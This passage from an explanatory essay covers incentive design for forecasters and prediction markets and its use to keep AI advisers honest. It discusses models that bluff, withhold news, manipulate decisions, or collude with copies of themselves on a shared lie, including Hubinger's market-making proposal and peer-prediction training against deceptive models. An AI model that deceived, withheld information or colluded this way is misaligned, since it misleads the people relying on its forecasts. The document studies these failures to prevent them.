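One way to remove this influence is to ask what would happen under each possible response. Hudson illustrates the influence with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single number is an honest forecast, because a forecast of 90% leads to care that cuts the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care and a risk of 90%. The best-scoring report is exactly 70%, which does not trigger the extra care, so the patients' risk stays at 90%.

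The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and use them to decide whether to provide that care. But a forecaster scored only on the option the hospital chooses does better by claiming that care would raise the risk above 90%, because the hospital then withholds care and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.09 instead of 0.16.

Hudson solves this by asking two or more forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. For each option, the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast. Suppose two forecasters both know that design A has a 60% chance of success and design B a 10% chance. Steering the company towards the more predictable design B no longer helps either forecaster, since it would improve both their scores equally.

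If one adviser falsely reports 5% for A, the company still builds A because the other reports 60%, and the adviser who lied loses about 0.30. If both report 5% for A, the company builds B and both earn zero. But either could earn about 0.30 by switching to 60%, which would lead the company to build A, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that the decision-maker gets its best option in every equilibrium of this arrangement. Any other symmetric rule that achieves this must also make the advisers' scores sum to zero in the same way, so developers are unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

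In an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately rewarded models during training for influencing the user's decision. Models trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the action the user chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. With the joint score, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. The joint score also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate, and when it compared two slightly different predictions from the same model, it worked faster than just removing the reward for influence.

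The proof assumes that all the advisers know the same true probabilities. When they don't, an adviser can gain by hiding information. Suppose the second adviser mistakenly believes that A has a 45% chance and B a 50% chance. If the first adviser honestly reports 60% for A, the company builds A, and the first adviser beats the second by 0.02. If the first adviser instead reports 45% for A and 10% for B, the company relies on the second adviser's 50% and builds B, and the first adviser wins by 0.16. Like a trader who waits, this adviser gains by leaving a rival's mistake uncorrected. Hudson's experiments included models with slightly different predictions and found no such dishonesty, but the difference is much larger when one adviser knows something important that the other doesn't.

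The arrangement also relies on each adviser wanting to outscore the other. Two copies of the same model that tell the same lie both earn zero, as they would if both were honest. If both had the same outside stake in design B, and it was worth more to each than the 0.30 it could earn by abandoning the lie alone, they could keep lying.

### Which of these failures does trading profit share?

An outside stake distorts a trade the same way it distorts a report. The launch market pays a trader k = $500 times the improvement in the Brier score. If a higher price also brings a trader with an 80% belief an outside benefit of m = $100, the trader's best single move is to raise the price to 0.90. Other traders can correct this distortion in a market, but no one can do so when a company asks a single adviser for a forecast. In the launch market, another trader with an 80% belief would expect to earn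 $5 by moving the price back to 0.80.

Traders can also mislead each other outside the market. Sempere and Lawsen describe an apparently fake poll of a US Senate race, published in 2017. The next day, the price of a contract on the sitting senator on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then ended the day at 70. The poll's creators may have wanted attention more than profit, but anyone who knew it was fake could have bought the contracts cheaply.

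Prizes for the most profitable traders reward long-shot bets for the same reason that prizes for the best score reward extreme forecasts. Even without a prize, a trader earns more when others lack its evidence, so rewarding profit discourages traders from sharing evidence, just as ranking discourages forecasters.

Markets that guide decisions have the same weakness as a single adviser. In an example from Chen, Kash and colleagues, a company runs one market on whether solar power would be profitable and another on wind power. It will invest in whichever has the higher price and cancel the trades in the other market. The prices imply a two-thirds chance for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. If the trader corrects only the solar price, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the solar trades are void.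 If the trader also pushes the wind price to zero, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 under the scoring rule in the example.

Traders who can influence the outcome may be more dangerous than forecasters who can. If the company pays $1 minus the Brier score, a manager who has reported a 20% chance of an on-time launch would gain 60 cents by delaying it. A manager who has sold 300 launch contracts at 0.50 would gain $300 from the same delay. The company sets the stake when it pays by score, but a trader can increase the stake by trading more.

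*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies two traders who also determine the result. Each has a private signal and casts a vote of 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. Alice trades first against a market scoring rule that starts at 0.50, then Bob may trade, and then both vote. If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice moves the price to her honest estimate of the result. But if he is likely enough to trade, she moves it to a fixed level that leaves him a share of the profit. With the Brier score, she can raise it to 0.75. In one example, a 5% chance that Bob will trade is enough. If Bob does trade, he raises the price to 1 and both vote 1, whatever their signals were. The final price then matches the result, and Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob 0.0625 at the sponsor's expense. If Bob doesn't trade, the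 price stays at 0.75. Alice votes 1 and Bob votes according to his signal, so the result is 0.5 or 1. In both cases the price reveals almost nothing about the signals the sponsor was paying to learn.

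## How can several advisers be rewarded so that they share what they know early?

In the example with two deliveries, Alice waits because the market pays her for correcting whatever price Bob leaves. A company that wants her news at once has to change what she gains by waiting. It can do this in several ways, but each has a drawback, such as a larger subsidy or a weaker reward for finding things out.

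### Asking each adviser separately

The company can ask Alice and Bob privately for their forecasts and pay each according to the score of their own forecast, without subtracting anyone else's score. Alice then gains nothing by leaving Bob with a worse forecast.

The difficulty is combining the answers. If both deliveries will be on time, Alice and Bob each report 50%, so the average is also 50%, although the launch is certain to be on time. In a market, they would have reached the right answer by learning from each other's moves. The company can reach it only if it knows what each 50% means. In the case of the two test reports, two forecasts of 80% together justify 94% if the advisers have read different reports, but only 80% if they have read the same one. The advisers may be unable to say which is true. Ban points out that experts often don't know which part of their belief comes from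 information that only they have.

Combining the private forecasts sometimes adds no information, as in the earlier example with two coins, where seeing only one leaves the probability at 50%. A company that knows which facts matter can instead ask about them directly, such as how each coin landed or whether each component will arrive on time.

### Making late reports worth less

If the company wants advisers to learn from each other, it could let each of them report only once. Ban describes a rule that has the same effect by paying each adviser only for the lowest of its scores. Advisers may report as often as they like, but a second report can only reduce their expected pay. The rule makes reports truthful, but it doesn't make advisers report early. If Alice and Bob each report once and can choose when, Alice still prefers to report after Bob, because she then earns $0.347 instead of $0.216.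 An adviser that learns something after its only report also has no reason to share it, and one that can open a second account can evade the rule.

A more direct remedy is to pay less for late moves. Cutting the payment for Alice's last move by 40% lowers her average gain from waiting to $0.208, slightly less than she earns by revealing her news at once. The break-even cut is about 38%, based on her average gains across good and bad news. When her news is good, revealing it earns her only $0.144, so it takes a cut of about 59% to make her reveal it at once, assuming Bob learns nothing from her silence.

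No percentage cut stops her from bluffing under the log score. Her gain from a bluff that Bob fully believes has no upper limit, so even 1% of that gain is unlimited.

Ban solves this problem for most signals by attaching a weight to each report instead of to each payment. The weight depends on when the adviser made the report, and the adviser earns

(weight of new report × its score) − (weight of old report × its score).

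The scores here must never be positive, so the Brier version uses minus the squared gap. Suppose the company uses it for the two deliveries and gives Alice's first report a weight of 1. If she has bad news and bluffs by raising the price to 0.50, her report loses 0.25. Half the time Bob has good news and sets the price to 1, and Alice then gains the weight of Bob's report by replacing it. Her average gain is half of Bob's weight, so bluffing raises her total score only if that weight is above one half. Waiting has the same threshold, because it loses 0.0625 and gains 0.125 times Bob's weight. The threshold is also the same when Alice has good news. If every report after Alice's first has a weight below one half, she does best by telling the truth immediately, provided that Bob is truthful too.

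The discount lets an adviser that knows nothing earn money by repeating the current forecast at a lower weight. In the example, repeating a price of 0.50 at half the weight earns 12.5 cents on average. The company can't withhold this payment, because the scheme would then become the simpler discount that fails to stop bluffing. Advisers also earn little for late news, so they have little reason to keep looking. If each report has half the weight of the one before, the eleventh has about a thousandth of the weight of the first.

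The company rarely knows the smallest discount that would work, because it depends on how the advisers' signals are related. Ban suggests discounting by the number of reports instead of by the clock, so that the weight falls fastest when many advisers are reacting to the same news. That is when their private information is most closely related and an early report can mislead the most. The company can reset the weights at unannounced moments so they don't become too small.

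### Paying everyone for the joint forecast

The company could instead pay every adviser according to the score of their final joint forecast. Alice and Bob then both want that forecast to be accurate, so neither gains by misleading the other. Ban proves that this arrangement leads to truthful reports and full disclosure, but not to early disclosure, since only the last forecast counts. The company can encourage advisers to share earlier by scoring the joint forecast every day, because each day of silence then lowers everyone's pay.

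Freeloading is harder to prevent. If each adviser receives the full score, one that contributes nothing earns as much as the others, and the company's costs rise with every adviser it adds. Ban warns against refusing to pay advisers who merely repeat the current forecast, since they would then make small, meaningless changes to it. If the advisers split one payment, each receives only part of the value its research adds, so it has less reason to do the research.

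*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, a 2020 forum post, proposes group scores as a remedy for secrecy in forecasting tournaments. It also mentions Shapley values, which credit each member of a group with their average contribution over every possible order of joining. For the two deliveries, Alice would contribute $0.216 if she came first and $0.347 if she came second. She would receive the average, $0.281, whenever she actually reported, so waiting would gain her nothing. But the company would need to know what the forecast would have been without her, which is easier to find out from programs that it can rerun than from people who have already talked to each other.

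The post also suggests separating the people who gather information from those who make forecasts. The forecasters would decide which information deserved credit, and they would lose nothing by crediting a gatherer, because the two groups would not compete for the same reward.

### Markets that ignore the order of reports

Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, look for payments that make honesty the best policy even when other traders are dishonest. In one of their examples, a software company runs a market on whether it will release a program in March or June. The market starts at 50% for March and pays by the log score. One agent believes the chance of March is 40%, and another believes it is 70%. The first agent expects to earn 0.020 by trading first and 0.192 by trading second, because it would then move the price from 70% to 40% instead of from 50% to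 40%.

To discourage delay, Ghoneim and Williamson pay each agent as if it had reported after whichever forecast in the market's history would give it the highest expected payment. The agent with the 40% belief then expects 0.192 no matter when it reports. To discourage misleading moves, they also have each agent state the belief it would have held without hearing from others. The market compares each agent's forecast with the other agents' private beliefs, which that agent's trades can't influence.

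Unlike payments in an ordinary market scoring rule, these payments do not offset each other from one trader to the next. With the Brier score and a starting price of 0.50, an ordinary market costs the company at most 25 cents per dollar of scale, while the new version could cost up to $1 per agent, or $3 for three agents. With the log score, the new version's cost has no upper limit. Ghoneim and Williamson show that no cheaper payment would remove the incentive to delay in their model.

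The model assumes that an agent hears the same things from others no matter when it reports, which leaves out one of the main reasons for waiting. The private beliefs are also unreliable, because an agent's private belief affects only what other agents earn.

Their most ambitious version, which is meant to work under any conditions, fails for a simpler reason. Once the outcome is known, it scores both of an agent's statements and pays the larger amount. Suppose the market uses the Brier score and the only other agent privately believes the probability is 50%. An agent that believes it is 80% and says so both times expects to earn 9 cents. If it instead says 100% in one statement and 0% in the other, it earns 25 cents whatever happens.

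### Training agents to consider only the present move

Another approach is to change the agent instead of the payment. A myopic agent has no reason to wait or bluff under a market scoring rule, so a developer could try to create one by crediting each move only with its immediate reward.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, relies on this idea. It trains two models to answer a yes-or-no question:

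1. A market maker predicts the probability that a human will give after reading the arguments on the question.
2. A trader writes an argument. Its reward is the size of the change that the argument causes in the market maker's next prediction.
3. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.
4. The market maker's reward depends on how close each of its predictions was to the human's final view. The developer keeps the market maker and discards the trader.

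The proposal works only if the trader is myopic. Suppose one decisive fact would move the prediction from 50% to 90%. A trader that cares about its total reward could first use a misleading argument to lower the prediction to 30%, then reveal the fact to raise it to 90%. This moves the prediction by a total of 80 points, compared with 40 if it reveals the fact immediately. A myopic trader reveals the fact immediately because that earns 40 points, while the misleading argument would earn only 20.

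The market maker predicts an opinion instead of an outcome, so if a false argument still persuades people after they have heard every reply, the most accurate market maker predicts the false belief. Hubinger acknowledges this risk and suggests letting the trader question earlier copies of itself to expose their lies.

A commenter on the proposal raises a further difficulty. Suppose the question is how many of a very large number of coins landed heads. The models can see every coin, but the human sees only those the trader reveals and assumes half of the rest are heads. If the trader reveals one random coin at a time, each coin shifts the human's estimate by half a head, so the trader earns a reward at every step. If the market maker predicted the true total from the start and never changed its answer, the trader would earn nothing. The commenter therefore doubts that training would lead to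 the true total.

Hubinger replies that a trader is not myopic in the intended sense if it considers how its own habits have shaped the market maker's earlier predictions. To train a trader that ignores this, he recommends a method that credits only the present step. This avoids rewarding the trader for looking further ahead, but he says it doesn't guarantee that the trader will be myopic. He proposes also checking the model's internal workings, and expects it to be easier to detect whether a model plans over several steps at all than to tell how far ahead it plans.

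Crediting only the present move therefore makes myopia the best policy under the reward, but training may not produce it. A model may retain longer-term goals from earlier training, and a developer who keeps the models that earned the most over whole markets may select ones that plan. A myopic reward also doesn't guarantee openness, since the Q-learners that gave no weight to future profit still held back because of a learning error. A developer could test for planning by giving an agent the same first move in two markets, one where it will trade again and one where it won't. A myopic agent should behave the same way in both.

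### What happened when language models tried market making

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version of Hubinger's proposal on 16 language models. Each model played both market maker and trader. The market maker gave an answer, its reasons and a probability, and the trader wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible. This continued until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or the market maker had given ten judgments. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points, averaged over the models in each family.

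| Questions | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral intuitions (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The results behind the averages varied widely. Qwen 14B improved by 20 points on the justice questions, while GPT-OSS-120B got worse on four of the five sets. Across all models and sets, accuracy fell in 22 of 80 cases. Most of the Llama family's gain on common misconceptions came from its largest model, which improved by 17 points.

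The gain is measured against the model's first answer, so some of it may come from having more attempts rather than from the trader's arguments. Gho and colleagues also compared the method with AI debate, in which models argue for opposing answers, and found that market making was up to 8% more accurate. The stopping rule is loose because probabilities of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.50 count as agreement, even though 0.45 and 0.60 are on opposite sides of one half.

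These experiments provide little evidence about whether myopic training makes agents share information. The models were prompted, not trained to do the task or to be myopic. The trader had no private information because it was the same model as the market maker. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both acted in good faith, and they note that rewarding the trader for large changes could encourage deceptive arguments.

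### When nobody will learn the outcome

Scoring rules and ordinary markets both need an outcome to determine what each adviser is paid. If the company rejects a supplier, it never learns whether that supplier would have delivered on time. One alternative is peer prediction, which pays an adviser according to how well its report predicts another adviser's report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) credits the method to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues.

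Suppose Alice and Bob have each read one of the two test reports, and the company asks each of them only whether their report was favourable. The chance that Bob's report was favourable is 68% if Alice's was favourable and 32% if hers was unfavourable. The company converts Alice's answer into the corresponding forecast and penalises her by the forecast's Brier score, measured against Bob's answer. The table shows her expected penalty when her report was favourable.

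| Alice says | Bob is honest | Bob always says "favourable" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.218 | 0.102 |
| Unfavourable | 0.347 | 0.462 |

Honesty is best for Alice if Bob is honest, but both earn more if they always say "favourable", whatever they have read. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that such uninformative agreements can pay at least as well as honesty, and *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) describes how advisers could conspire to raise their payments. The method also needs related signals. It couldn't elicit news about the two deliveries, because whether Alice's component is late is unrelated to whether Bob's is.

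The form of the answer also affects how agents respond to a payment rule. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies agents that hold detailed evidence but may answer only yes or no. Under several well-known payment rules, most of the equilibria that theorists had found for yes-or-no evidence disappear in this setting. An AI adviser that reads a thousand documents before giving a one-word answer is in this position.

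A self-resolving market applies peer prediction to a sequence of forecasts. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, each agent sees the earlier forecasts and adds its own once. After every forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and the market pays each agent for how much closer it moved the price to that forecast. If the final forecast is r, the payment for changing the price from old to new is

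r ln(new/old) + (1 − r) ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)).

An agent that moved the price from 0.50 to 0.80 earns $0.331 if the final forecast is 90%. The last few agents receive a flat fee instead, because they could influence the forecast that would otherwise determine their pay. Suppose the price is 0.50 and an agent's evidence justifies 60%, but the agent considers claiming 80%. Each later agent has a test report of the usual quality and believes the claim. The table shows the agent's expected payment in dollars.

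| Test reports behind the final forecast that the agent can't see | Honest 60% | False 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.020 | −0.002 |

The exaggeration raises an adviser's reward at first because it makes the final forecaster more confident, and agreeing with a confident forecast earns more. Four independent reports are enough to outweigh this effect. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when enough information arrives later.

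The proof requires agents to start with the same beliefs and to have signals that are independent once the outcome is known. Under those conditions, an ordinary market with the log score already leads to early disclosure. The design therefore solves the problem of the missing outcome, but not the problem of Alice and the two deliveries.

Agents can still agree on a falsehood. They all earn nothing if everyone repeats the same forecast, but if everyone swaps yes and no, they earn exactly as much as they would by being honest. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also warns that the last trader has great power over everyone's pay, and that groups with different starting beliefs might dismiss each other as foolish and push the price back and forth. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts or putting trusted agents at the end.

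There is little evidence from real markets. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market was right about 75% of the outcomes, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so its success doesn't show that they would have been honest if they had known final prices would determine their pay.

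*Evidence Markets* (2026) describes markets in which traders submit the evidence that decides the result. A trader could submit only evidence that favours its own position, so the design is meant to limit how much a trader can gain by withholding evidence.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to train and evaluate language models without giving the scoring system the right answers. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely a first model's answer is, both before and after seeing a second model's answer to the same question. The second model's reward is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An answer that the second model would give whatever it believed doesn't help the expert, so it earns nothing.

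Qiu and colleagues used peer-prediction rewards to train a model with 8 billion parameters that deliberately harmful training had made less truthful. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. In their evaluations, models that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

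They prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium in which every model scores as high as it could in any other. Other equilibria may score equally well. If the models consistently swapped true and false, an expert that knew about the swap would learn just as much from their answers. The score also can't reveal an error that all the models share, since it compares answers only with each other. This is a particular concern for advisers built from the same underlying model.

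Qiu and colleagues prove that when starting beliefs differ, honesty is approximately the best policy if the pool of models is large and varied. Their formula gives a pool size that is always sufficient, though a smaller pool may be enough. For a yes-or-no question with moderate disagreement (both of their measures of variation equal to 1), about 1,300 participants and as many experts are enough to limit the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% confidence.

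### A company with three AI advisers

Suppose the launch now needs three components, each with an independent 50% chance of arriving on time. The company runs three AI advisers, and each can read a different supplier's messages, which show for certain whether that supplier's component will be on time. The company trains the advisers on improvements in the Brier score and subtracts 0.05 from an adviser's reward for the computing time that reading takes. The table shows how much reading the messages adds to an adviser's expected reward before that deduction. The second row and the last two assume that the other advisers involved have already read their messages and revealed what they learned.

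| What the company rewards | Gain from reading the messages |
|---|---|
| The adviser's forecast for its own component | 0.250 |
| An equal share in the joint launch forecast | 0.021 |
| The adviser's private launch forecast | 0.016 |
| Market on the launch, moving first | 0.016 |
| Market on the launch, moving second | 0.031 |
| Market on the launch, moving last | 0.063 |

Only the reward based on the forecast for the adviser's own component makes reading worthwhile for all three advisers. In the market, the last adviser would gain enough from reading if the other two had revealed their news, but those two have no reason to find out their news, and without it the last adviser's gain falls to 0.016. The company could make reading worthwhile by multiplying the rewards by at least 2.4 for the equal shares and 3.2 for the market. The advisers in the market would then read the messages but still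 want to move last.

The company should therefore ask each adviser about its own component every day and score each answer separately. An adviser that learns something on Monday and hides it until Friday makes four forecasts worse and gains nothing on the fifth. If the messages were less conclusive and the advisers answered 90%, 90% and 95%, the company could multiply these to get a 77% chance of an on-time launch, which is enough to book the advertising.

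Multiplying the advisers' forecasts is wrong if one event, such as a port strike, could delay several components. An adviser that reads about a strike benefits from adjusting its own forecast, but gains nothing more by mentioning the strike. So the company should give all the answers and messages to a fourth model that forecasts the launch, and add a small share of that model's score to each adviser's reward. A small share is enough because mentioning the strike takes almost no effort. The company should not rank the advisers against each other, since each would then gain from the others' mistakes.

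For questions about rejected suppliers, three advisers are too few for peer prediction to be reliable, especially if they are copies of one model. A person could instead investigate one such question in twenty, chosen at random after the advisers have answered. If the company scores only those answers, the advisers still do best by answering all twenty honestly, because they can't tell in advance which one will count. However, only a twentieth of the questions then provide a reward for training.
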